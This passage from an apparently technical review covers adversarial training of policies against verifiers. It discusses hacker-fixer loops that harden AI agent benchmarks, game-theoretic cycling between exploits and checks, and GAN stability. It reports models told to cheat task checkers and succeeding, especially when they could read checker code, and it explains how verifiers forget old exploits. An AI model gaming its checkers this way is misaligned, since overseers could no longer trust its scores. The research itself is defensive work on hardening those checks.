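The entropy $\mathcal{H}(y)$ is largest when all tasks are equally likely, so the term $\alpha\mathcal{H}(y)$ discourages the generator from putting all the probability on one task. The term also gives the generator a single best response to each policy. Monette and colleagues prove that if the generator's learning rate is much larger than the policy's, training finds a policy whose regularized worst-case score is nearly stationary, meaning that small changes to the policy's parameters would barely improve the score. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee in the field.

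The proof shows only that training reaches such a policy at some point, not that it ends there. The equilibrium is also only local, meaning that neither player can gain much from a small step but either might gain from a large one. The earlier guarantee of solving every solvable task therefore doesn't carry over. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still states that guarantee as conditional on reaching a Nash equilibrium.

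The version of NCC that performed best also departs from the theory. It uses PPO, replaces low-scoring tasks during training and often scores tasks by learnability, for which the proof doesn't hold. Monette and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in two of three environments. The largest gain, on a set of grid-world puzzles, appeared only when tasks were scored by learnability. On simple mazes, where a program could compute the true regret, scoring by regret produced the policy that did best on the hardest solvable cases. This suggests that regret falls short elsewhere partly because it has to be estimated.

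All of these schemes assume that the environment's checker is right. They calculate regret from the checker's reward, so if the antagonist finds an exploit that the protagonist hasn't, the generator treats the task as one the protagonist can still learn a lot from. Better task selection can't correct this, so the developer has to repair the checker.

### Hacker-fixer loops

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, began by measuring how many checkers need repair. They took 1,968 command-line tasks for AI agents from five benchmarks. Three frontier models tried to pass each task's checker without doing the task or seeing the checker's code. An LLM judge then removed the attempts that solved the task honestly.

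The models found exploits in 323 tasks, or 16%. Many of these tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, so fixing one would have left the others open. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks the judge flagged and found no false alarms. They had told the models to cheat, so the figure measures how many tasks an agent can cheat on rather than how often agents cheat unprompted. The count is also somewhat uncertain, because *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up by an overlapping group (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), lists the same number of successful hacks, 3,632, but across 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%.

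Zhong and colleagues' remedy alternates three language-model agents:

1. The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and later ones can draw on summaries of those that failed.
2. The fixer reads the successful attempt and edits the checker to block it. If it decides that the hacker solved the task honestly, it leaves the checker alone.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the edited checker. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

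Like PAIRED's antagonist, the solver is there to show that the task is still possible. Without it, the fixer could block every exploit by rejecting everything. The main evidence that an output is bad is that the hacker was told to cheat. But a quarter of the passing attempts in the audit were honest solutions, which the fixer or a judge has to catch.

Two additions help the hacker and fixer find and fix more flaws in the checker. During hardening, the hacker can read the checker's code, which a policy in training normally can't do. Fixers working on similar tasks also share their repairs. None of the three agents learns during the process, so only the checker changes.

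### Attack success from one repair to the next

On KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics chips, Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer. To test the result, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 133 attack programs based on 15 publicly known exploits, without seeing the checker's code. The researchers scored these same programs against successive versions of one checker, whose design all the tasks share.

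The versions the loop produced were far too strict, so after it ended the researchers had the fixer relax two checks that were rejecting honest programs. The table shows both sets of results.

| Iteration | Attacks that passed, before relaxing | Honest programs accepted, before relaxing | Attacks that passed, after relaxing | Honest programs accepted, after relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 62% | 98% | – | – |
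| 2 | – | – | 17% | 98% |
| 5 | 5% | 0% | 41% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 11 | 0% | 94% | 0% | 98% |
| 13 (final) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Progress was uneven. At iteration 5 the checker seemed to stop nearly every attack, but it also rejected every honest program. After it was relaxed, it let 41% of the attacks through. By iteration 8 the defence no longer depended on excessive strictness.

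The strictness arose because the researchers had replaced the solver on this benchmark with a single reference program to save time. That program didn't use a standard function that honest solutions commonly call, so it still passed when the fixer blocked the function along with the exploits. The fixer identified and corrected the problem at iteration 11, but later imported the faulty check again from the shared repairs.

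On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of 77 command-line tasks, a language model did act as the solver. The success rate of known exploits fell from 50% before hardening to 39% after. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received no hints, its success rate fell from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that the checkers accepted also fell, from 76% to 65%.

Zeng and colleagues designed their follow-up method to avoid that drawback. It moves the checker to a separate workspace and copies over only the files the checker needs to grade, so an agent can't tamper with the checker directly. A repair must then pass a review, accept known honest solutions and let a new solver succeed. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks while a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the hardening.

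| State of the checkers | Honest attempts accepted | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspace only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 iterations | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
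| After 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Moving the checker produced most of the improvement against attackers who couldn't read its code, and the rate barely changed after the fifth iteration. The move helped little against attackers who could read the code, and the repairs were still slowly improving the results against them at the end.

Repeated attacks exposed weaknesses that a single round of repair left in place. When the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and repaired each checker once, with the same safeguards for honest solutions, code-reading attacks still worked 83.3% of the time. In one task, the fixer's first repair added a function to block an exploit, and the hacker next targeted a weakness in that function.

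### Weak hackers and strong attackers

A developer has to harden a checker using today's models, but the policies it later scores may be more capable. In both studies the hardening also worked against stronger attackers, though how well depended on what the attackers could see. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues' hardened checker stopped all 49 attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro made without hints, whereas the model had succeeded 76% of the time against the original checker. The success rate of Claude Opus 4.7, which comes from a different developer, fell from 61% to zero.

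Neither attacker could read the checker's code. When Zeng and colleagues hardened 53 KernelBench tasks with their own method, Claude Opus 5 also failed every time without the checker's code, but succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could read it. On Terminal Bench, the three strong attackers they tested succeeded in 40% to 63% of attempts when they could read the code.

The weak hacker's access to the code explains much of the transfer. When Zeng and colleagues removed that access during hardening, Opus 5's final success rate on Terminal Bench rose from 12.1% to 25.8% when Opus 5 couldn't see the code, and from 63.1% to 91.2% when it could. A weaker model can partly make up for being weaker by knowing more than the attacker, but this helps less if the attacker can get the same information.

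### When the loop stops

Zhong and colleagues' loop stops when the hacker fails three times in a row, when the fixer judges three successive hacks to be honest solutions, or after ten iterations. In the first case, it labels the task robust. This label can be badly wrong. In a KernelBench run where the hacker couldn't read the code and fixers didn't share repairs, the loop labeled the checker robust after two iterations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks with known exploits still succeeded 52% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded as often as it had against the original checker. The full version of the loop was still finding new exploits when its run ended, although the test attacks had stopped working several iterations earlier.

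Zeng and colleagues use a stricter stopping rule. Their loop stops after three failures only if it has accepted at least one repair and no earlier attempt on the current version earned the target reward. Otherwise it continues for up to 15 iterations, at an average cost of about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task. Some tasks need a different environment rather than more iterations. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the right procedure and a shortcut leave identical traces, so no checker limited to those traces can tell them apart.

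The policy a developer wants to train usually takes no part in these loops. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a hacker of the same model generation would find similar exploits, and Zeng and colleagues leave hardening during reinforcement learning to future work. Neither group trained a policy on the repaired tasks. A policy in training would be a more persistent attacker than the ones they tested, because it would learn from the score of every attempt. With only three attempts per task and no access to the code, Opus 5 found an exploit in 17.6% of the hardened Terminal Bench tasks.

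## Why the two sides can cycle

In a hacker-fixer loop, repairs accumulate in the checker's code, so blocking a new exploit doesn't normally unblock an old one. But when the verifier is a neural network, training it to catch one exploit can make it worse at catching an earlier one, and the policy can then go back to that earlier exploit. A game with only two exploits shows when this happens and what would stop it.

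### A game with two exploits

Suppose a policy can do honest work, which earns 0.6, or use exploit A or exploit B. An exploit earns 1 if the verifier misses it and 0 if the verifier catches it. The verifier can check for only one exploit per round, and it gains whatever the policy loses.

| Policy's choice | Reward if the verifier checks for A | Reward if the verifier checks for B |
|---|---|---|
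| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exploit A | 0 | 1 |
| Exploit B | 1 | 0 |

If the players take turns and each switches to its best response, they go round in a loop:

1. The verifier is checking for A, so the policy uses B and earns 1.
2. The verifier switches to checking for B, and the policy's reward drops to 0.
3. The policy switches to A and earns 1 again.
4. The verifier switches back to checking for A, the reward drops to 0, and the loop restarts.

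The policy never tries honest work, because whenever it chooses, an unchecked exploit gives a higher reward. If all turns last equally long, its average reward is 0.5, which is less than it would have received from steady honest work. The verifier makes no progress either, although a developer who tested it right after each update would find that it caught everything the policy was doing.

The cycling stops if the verifier chooses its check by tossing a coin. Each exploit then earns 0.5 on average, so honest work is the best response. The coin can be slightly biased. If the verifier checks for A with probability $q$, exploit A earns $1-q$ and exploit B earns $q$, so honesty is best whenever $q$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. An honest policy and any such $q$ form a Nash equilibrium.

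If honest work earns only 0.4, no choice of $q$ makes it the policy's best option, because the better of the two exploits always earns at least 0.5. In equilibrium the policy uses each exploit half the time, and the verifier catches half of its attempts. With $n$ exploits and one random check, each exploit gets through with probability $1-1/n$, so with ten exploits honest work would have to earn at least 0.9 to match them. Random checking is therefore least useful on hard tasks, where honest attempts often fail and earn little.

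### Forgetting and disengagement

The honest equilibrium is fragile. Once the policy always works honestly, the verifier gets the same reward whichever exploit it checks for, so its reward doesn't keep $q$ near 0.5. If noise in training moves $q$ to 0.7, exploit B earns 0.7, and cheating is again more profitable than honest work. Forgetting starts with this kind of drift. A reward model retrained only on the policy's recent outputs has the same problem, because when those outputs contain no exploits, its training loss no longer depends on how it would score one.

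The problem gets worse if checking reduces the verifier's reward at all. Suppose each check reduces it by 0.01 and the verifier may skip checking. Against an honest policy, the verifier does best never to check, and then both exploits earn 1. The only equilibrium includes some cheating. The verifier checks in 80% of rounds, half of them for each exploit, which lowers an exploit's average reward to 0.6. The policy cheats in 2% of rounds, just enough for the average gain from a check to equal the 0.01 penalty. Stores of old attacks, like the one in ARA, make up for the verifier's missing incentive to keep checking an honest policy.

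The race ends if the verifier can check for both exploits at once. When the policy switches from A to B, the verifier adds a check for B and keeps the one for A. Both exploits now earn 0, so honest work is the best response even if it is worth only 0.4. The cycle therefore depended on the verifier's limited capacity, which may partly explain why larger verifiers were harder to exploit in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment. A real task has far more than two exploits, though, and the race continues until the verifier can check for every exploit the policy can find.

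Blocking every exploit can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from, which is a form of disengagement. Suppose 99% of the policy's outputs use A or B when the second check arrives. All of those outputs now score 0, and the policy can learn only from its rare honest attempts. If GRPO compares eight outputs per prompt, about 92% of the groups will contain no honest attempt. The policy learns nothing from these groups because every output in them scores 0.

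### Small steps instead of best responses

Neural networks don't jump to a best response. They take small steps along a gradient, and this changes the path. Take the version in which honest work is worth 0.4, and leave honest work out, since the policy doesn't use it in equilibrium. Let the policy use exploit A with probability $\tfrac12 + x$ and B otherwise, and let the verifier check for A with probability $\tfrac12 + y$. The policy's expected reward is

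$$\tfrac12 - 2xy.$$

Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the policy and the verifier are playing the bilinear game $f(x,y) = xy$, in which the policy picks $x$ to minimize $f$ and the verifier picks $y$ to maximize it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where both players toss fair coins.

If both players update at the same moment with step size $s$, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - s\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + s\,x_t.$$

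Squaring both equations and adding them makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+s^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium grows at every step. With $s = 0.1$ it grows by 1% per step, so after 100 steps it is $1.01^{100} \approx 2.70$ times as large. By then the players have circled the equilibrium about one and a half times and are 1.64 times as far from it as when they began. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. With $s = 0.01$, circling the equilibrium the same number of times takes 1,000 steps, and the squared distance still grows by about 10%. In the exploit game the probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the spiral carries the players out to nearly pure strategies, much like those in the best-response loop.

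Taking turns removes the outward drift. The verifier now responds to the policy's new position, so its update is $y_{t+1} = y_t + s\,x_{t+1}$. The two squares change by

$$x_{t+1}^2 - x_t^2 = -s\,y_t(x_{t+1}+x_t), \qquad y_{t+1}^2 - y_t^2 = s\,x_{t+1}(y_{t+1}+y_t).$$

Adding these equations shows that $x^2 + y^2 - s\,xy$ never changes. For $s$ below 2, this keeps the players on an ellipse around the equilibrium, so they never reach it unless they start there. With $s = 0.1$, their distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 5%. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves the general result for bilinear games with any number of dimensions. Extragradient and optimistic updates, which correct each step with an extra or remembered gradient, spiral inwards in this game.

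### When only the average converges

Although the alternating players never settle, their average position does. The verifier's update rule gives $y_{t+1} - y_t = s\,x_{t+1}$. Adding this up over $T$ steps and dividing by $sT$ gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t = \frac{y_T - y_0}{sT}.$$

The ellipse bounds the numerator, so the average of $x$ shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/T$, and so does the average of $y$. If the players start at distance 1 with $s = 0.1$, the average of $x$ is within about 0.02 of zero after 1,000 steps, while the players themselves are still about as far from zero as when they started. With simultaneous updates the numerator is not bounded, and *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that the average diverges along with the players. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient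 Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) extends the $1/T$ rate to alternating players with bounded strategies, such as probabilities, provided the equilibrium lies away from the bounds and the steps are small enough.

A developer could use the average by keeping old verifiers and picking one at random for each output. In the exploit game, a verifier picked from those saved over many cycles would check for A about half the time, which makes honest work, worth 0.6, the best response. The latest verifier alone might check for A nearly always or hardly ever. Averaging the parameters of neural networks is different, because the resulting network doesn't generally behave like a random choice among the originals.

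### Descent and rotation

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, explain why gradient descent settles for one model but can circle for two. Let $\xi$ be the vector that lists each player's gradient of its own loss, and let $H$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\xi$. Any square matrix splits into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$H = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac12(H + H^\top), \qquad A = \tfrac12(H - H^\top).$$

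If $A$ is zero everywhere, all the players are in effect descending a single shared function, so gradient descent behaves as it does for one model. If $S$ is zero everywhere, the players rotate. In the limit of very small steps, the quantity $\tfrac12\lVert\xi\rVert^2$ then stays constant, much as energy does for a frictionless pendulum. For $f = xy$, the player choosing $x$ has loss $xy$ and the other has loss $-xy$, so

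$$\xi = (y, -x), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $S$ is zero, and the constant quantity is half the squared distance from the equilibrium, so the players move in a circle.

The exploit game rotates because the verifier gains by checking for A more when the policy uses it more, while the policy gains by using A less when the verifier checks for it more. Opposed rewards alone don't produce rotation. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, two players have losses $x^2+y^2$ and $-(x^2+y^2)$. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, but neither player's choice affects what the other should do, so the matrix $A$ is zero.

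Most games contain both descent and rotation, and the outcome depends on their relative strength. Suppose each player in the bilinear game also has a pull of strength $\alpha$ back towards zero, which adds $\alpha$ to each diagonal entry of $S$. A simultaneous step now multiplies the squared distance by

$$(1-s\alpha)^2 + s^2.$$

With $s$ and $\alpha$ both equal to 0.1, this factor is 0.9901. After 100 steps, the squared distance shrinks to 37% of its starting value, whereas without the pull it grows to 270%. When the steps are short, even a weak pull can outweigh the outward drift.

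The matrix splits cleanly at each point, but the game as a whole may not. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) finds that games with continuous strategies don't separate straightforwardly into one game that only descends and another that only cycles. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) separates games this way when each player has a finite list of strategies. In its simulations, mixing in more of the descending game gradually broke up the cycles.

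### Recurrence under regularized learning

Many learning rules belong to a family called Follow the Regularized Leader. The player adds up what each strategy would have earned so far and chooses the mixture with the highest total after subtracting a penalty for extreme mixtures. The penalty doesn't grow with the total, so it affects how fast the player reacts without changing the payoffs of the game.

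*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) analyses this family in continuous time, the limit of very small steps. In two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies, the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, from almost any starting point. The proof tracks the differences between the strategies' running totals. A group of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, and a conserved quantity stops it from moving off to infinity, so it must return to positions it has already occupied. The result holds even if the players use different penalties.

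In the full exploit game, no equilibrium uses all three of the policy's options, so a second theorem by Mertikopoulos and colleagues applies. The players gradually abandon any option that no equilibrium uses and then keep moving among the rest. For one member of the family, the replicator dynamics, a short calculation shows what decides between honesty and cheating. Let $h$, $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities of honest work, exploit A and exploit B, and let $w$ be the value of honest work. Under these dynamics, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their rewards, so

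$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{ab}{h^2} = (1-q) + q - 2w = 1 - 2w.$$

The verifier's choice $q$ cancels out. When $w$ is 0.6, the ratio shrinks steadily, and the theorem implies that both exploits die out. When $w$ is 0.4, the ratio grows, honest work dies out, and the policy and verifier cycle through A and B forever. So at 0.6, the same game cycles under best responses, but the policy becomes honest under gradual learning. A co-training run may therefore cycle because the players respond abruptly, rather than because of the payoffs.

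The forgetting described above can begin even after the policy becomes honest, because the verifier stops adjusting its checks as the exploits disappear. The theorem rules this out because it assumes that the players see exact payoffs, with no noise to disturb $q$.

### Cycles that attract

In the bilinear game, a different starting point leads to a different loop, and a small change to the game can destroy them all. More stubborn cycles also exist. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a small term to the bilinear game:

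$$f(x,y) = xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12 y^2 - \tfrac14 y^4\right).$$

The new term pushes $y$ outwards when it is small and inwards when it is large. With very small steps, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $\varepsilon(y^2 - y^4)$. Averaged around a circle of radius $r$, this is

$$\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12 r^2 - \tfrac38 r^4\right),$$

which is positive when $r^2$ is below $4/3$ and negative when it is above. Players who start inside that circle drift out towards it, and players who start outside drift in. They end up on a loop that contains no equilibrium, nor even a point where both gradients are zero.

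Hsieh and colleagues prove that a wide range of training methods converge to such a loop with high probability if they start close enough to it. These include alternating updates, several updates per turn, and extragradient and optimistic methods. Extragradient solves the pure bilinear game, but in their simulation it became trapped when $\varepsilon$ was only 0.01. Success on $f = xy$ is therefore weak evidence that a method will prevent cycling elsewhere. Averaging isn't a reliable remedy either, because outside bilinear games the average can converge to a point that isn't a solution.

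Their second example has a stable solution that training is unlikely to find. A loop that repels the players surrounds the solution, and a loop that attracts them lies further out. Players who start outside the inner loop therefore move away from the solution, though they would have stayed there had they started close enough.

### What changes with large networks

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, which determine its probabilities through a complicated function. In *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) study a simple version, in which a smooth function maps each player's parameters to the probabilities it plays in a bilinear game. With two strategies each, the players still move in closed loops from suitable starting points, and their average probabilities converge to the equilibrium.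 But if the smooth function has a local optimum, training can stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium of the bilinear game.

The function that converts the policy's parameters into probabilities also affects how fast the policy learns. Suppose a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of using exploit A through the logistic function. For a given incentive, $p$ then changes at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$, which is over 600 times slower at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$. A policy that uses one exploit almost all the time is therefore slow to switch away from it, even after the verifier has started to catch it.

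Two networks can provably reach an equilibrium under much stricter conditions. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove this for zero-sum games between two-layer networks with random starting weights and alternating updates. Each player's part of the loss must be strongly convex in its network's output, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. This curvature supplies the descent that the bilinear game lacks. The networks' width must also grow with the cube of the number of training examples, so doubling the data would require networks eight times as wide. Language models have many layers, and their developers don't widen them in this way.

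The theorems that predict cycles also rest on assumptions that large-scale training breaks:

- Most of them require a zero-sum game, but co-training is often general-sum.
- The recurrence theorem assumes exact payoffs for every strategy, while a language model learns only from the outputs it happens to sample.
- Hsieh and colleagues allow noise but assume that the step size shrinks towards zero. In their simulations, constant steps led to the same loops.
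- The recurrence theorem also assumes a fixed list of strategies and sets no limit on how long a return takes. A language model can move on to an exploit it has never used before, or a run may end long before an old one comes back.

To identify a cycle, the developer has to check whether old exploits start working again. A reward curve that rises and falls is not enough, because each fall could follow the discovery and repair of a different exploit. Hsieh and colleagues say it is an open question whether attracting loops like theirs occur in large-scale training.

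## What generative adversarial networks show about stability

Most theorems about cycling describe small games or idealized networks, but researchers also have about a decade of practical experience with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pit two neural networks against each other to generate images. They have recorded how this training breaks down and worked out what stabilizes it.

### The game

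Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ looks at an image $x$ and estimates the probability that it is real. They play

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The generator is the policy, the discriminator is the verifier, and the real images supply the trusted labels. No one has to label images by hand, because every image in the dataset is real and every generated image is fake. But the labels record only where an image came from, not how good it is.

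Against a fixed generator, the discriminator's best response is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities of $x$ in the data and in the generator's output. If one kind of image is three times as common in the data as in the output, its score is 0.75, and the generator gains by producing more of it. Once the two distributions match, every image scores 0.5 and neither player can improve.

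Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches this point if the discriminator responds optimally at every step and the generator's distribution itself changes in small steps. In practice, training changes the networks' parameters rather than the distribution directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the proof does not apply in that case, because it depends on a convexity that neural networks lack.

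### How training fails

A discriminator that gets too far ahead leaves the generator with almost nothing to learn from, which is a form of disengagement. Suppose the discriminator uses the logistic function to turn a raw score into the probability $D$ that an image is real. Under the original objective, the generator's gradient with respect to that score has size $D$, which is only 0.001 when the discriminator is 99.9% sure that an image is fake. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximize $\log D$ instead, which gives a gradient of size $1-D$, or 0.999 in this case.

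*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) shows that as the discriminator approaches its optimum, the generator's gradient either vanishes or becomes very unstable, depending on the loss. In one experiment, the researchers froze a generator and trained a new discriminator against it. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude in the best case after 4,000 discriminator updates.

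In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of image, even when the training data are varied. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this could happen if the generator trained for too long without an update to the discriminator. Similarly, a policy can find one high-scoring answer and repeat it.

Discriminators also forget earlier fakes. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator's points bunched together, and the discriminator learned to give low scores to the region they occupied at the time. By step 3,500, it classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real. The generator kept moving around the circle, returning to places it had left, and never settled.

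They say the discriminator forgets because each update uses only the current fakes, and what it learns from those may not help it recognize earlier ones. On handwritten digits, they measured the discriminator's score along a random line through each real image. The score fell along the line at step 100,000 and rose along it at step 200,000, so the later discriminator had reversed what the earlier one had learned. A convolutional network trained on faces forgot less, so the amount of forgetting depends on the network and the data. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) gave a similar explanation and improved image and caption generation by adding methods that preserve what a network learned earlier.

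*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), the BigGAN paper, reports that making batches eight times larger raised the Inception Score, a measure of image quality, by 46%. But unlike smaller runs, these larger ones collapsed completely after roughly 150,000 to 730,000 steps, depending on the set-up. Some of the generator's weights grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. Limiting that growth did not prevent the collapse, so the researchers kept the version saved just before it.

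The discriminator had also memorized its training images. It classified over 98% of them correctly, but only 50–55% of images it had not seen, about the same as guessing. Training against it still produced the best image generator of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that its verifier would work on new inputs. Training on 292 million images stayed stable for far longer, perhaps because so many images are harder to memorize.

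### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two parameters. All the real data sit at the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number, $\theta$. The discriminator gives any number $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a higher score means more likely to be fake. It therefore has only a slope, $\psi$, to adjust. With $f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$, the objective is

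$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0),$$

which the generator minimizes and the discriminator maximizes. The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat.

Suppose $\theta$ starts above 0. The discriminator increases its slope to give the fake a higher score, and this slope pushes the generator down towards 0. The slope keeps increasing while $\theta$ is positive, so it is steepest when $\theta$ reaches 0, the correct value. The generator therefore overshoots, and the same thing happens on the other side.

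At $\theta = 0$, real and fake data are identical, so the discriminator performs equally well with any slope, and training does not push the slope toward zero. The same applies to the verifier in the exploit game once the policy is honest.

With very small steps, the players move near the equilibrium according to

$$\dot\theta = -\tfrac12\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = \tfrac12\theta,$$

where $\tfrac12$ is $f'(0)$. The eigenvalues of this system are $\pm\tfrac12 i$. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which the distance from equilibrium grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Here the real part is zero, so the players circle forever, as in the bilinear game. Mescheder and colleagues show that $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant even far from the equilibrium.

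A gradient penalty gives the discriminator a reason to flatten. It charges the discriminator for how sharply its score changes when its input changes slightly. In the Dirac-GAN this is a charge of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The second equation becomes $\dot\psi = \tfrac12\theta - \gamma\psi$, and the eigenvalues become

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}.$$

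The real part is now negative for any positive $\gamma$, so the players spiral inwards. The penalty acts like friction on a pendulum, so the quantity $\tfrac12(\theta^2+\psi^2)$, which was constant without it, now falls at the rate $\gamma\psi^2$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, each trip around the equilibrium cuts the players' distance from it to 28% of its previous value. At $\gamma = 1$ the rotation disappears and both eigenvalues are $-0.5$.

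Too strong a penalty slows convergence. At $\gamma = 5$ the eigenvalues are about $-0.05$ and $-4.95$, so the slower component takes about ten times as long to decay as at $\gamma = 1$. The penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator gets almost no gradient from it.

Restraining the verifier alone is enough to stop the orbit, without any change to the policy's own update. Giving the discriminator a fixed number of extra updates per turn does not stop it. Mescheder and colleagues also tried a faster learning rate for the discriminator on this example, which is the idea behind the two time-scale update rule, and the orbit remained.

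The result also holds for full-sized networks with either of two penalties, $R_1$, which penalizes the discriminator's gradient at real images, and $R_2$, which penalizes it at generated ones. The theorem is local, meaning that training must start close enough to an equilibrium. It also requires small learning rates and a generator that can reproduce the data exactly. None of these conditions is likely to hold at the start of a real run.

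### What stability costs

At BigGAN's scale, Brock and colleagues found that the $R_1$ penalty prevented collapse at its recommended strength but cut the Inception Score by 45%. The weakest setting that still prevented collapse cut the score by 20%. Other ways of restraining the discriminator involved a similar trade-off, so Brock and colleagues preferred to let their runs collapse after the generator had become good.

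*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this difficulty came from the loss function. The first of its two changes is to score each fake relative to a real image, using $f(D(G(z)) - D(x))$. This has the same form as the pairwise loss for reward models such as Cooper's. An ordinary discriminator can separate all the real images from all the fakes with one boundary, and the generator can then succeed by moving every fake just across it, which produces mode collapse. Comparing pairs in effect draws a boundary near each real image.

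The second change is to use $R_1$ and $R_2$ together. On a test set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, training with $R_1$ alone diverged quickly under both the old and new losses. Training with both penalties was stable, and the generator produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds with the old loss and all of them with the new one.

$R_1$ alone is enough for the local theorem but failed here, probably because fakes early in training look nothing like real images. A penalty applied only at real images lets the discriminator become extremely steep around the fakes, and its gradient there exploded in every failed run. For a reward model, this suggests enforcing smooth scores on the policy's current outputs as well as on the original training data, though nobody has shown that the result carries over to text.

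Once training was stable, Huang and colleagues removed many tricks from StyleGAN2, a widely used image GAN, and gave it more modern networks. The new model beat StyleGAN2 on 256-pixel faces, with a distance of 2.75 from the real images' statistics, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The new loss contributed little to this directly. In shorter runs, it reduced the distance from 12.46 to 11.65, and the modern networks then reduced it to 7.05. Those runs used networks less than a third the size of BigGAN's, so they don't show whether late collapse would return at a larger scale.

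### Discriminators as rewards

Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the GAN idea to reinforcement learning. A discriminator learns to tell the policy's behavior from an expert's, and its output becomes the policy's reward. An image generator can learn from the discriminator's gradient with respect to each pixel, but a policy that samples discrete actions or words gets only a score, so it has to learn by trial and error.

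Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator alongside an existing reward in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*. Their policy plays chords to accompany a live melody without access to the upcoming notes. When it trained only on how well the chords fitted the melody, it learned to repeat a few safe ones, and one musician complained of hearing "the same two chords".

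The researchers added the reward $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a chord sequence came from a human-composed song. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator updated once for every five policy updates. After that, it updated only when the average reward it had recently given the policy was above 1, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63. When it scored the policy's sequences lower than that, it stayed fixed until the policy learned to raise those scores.

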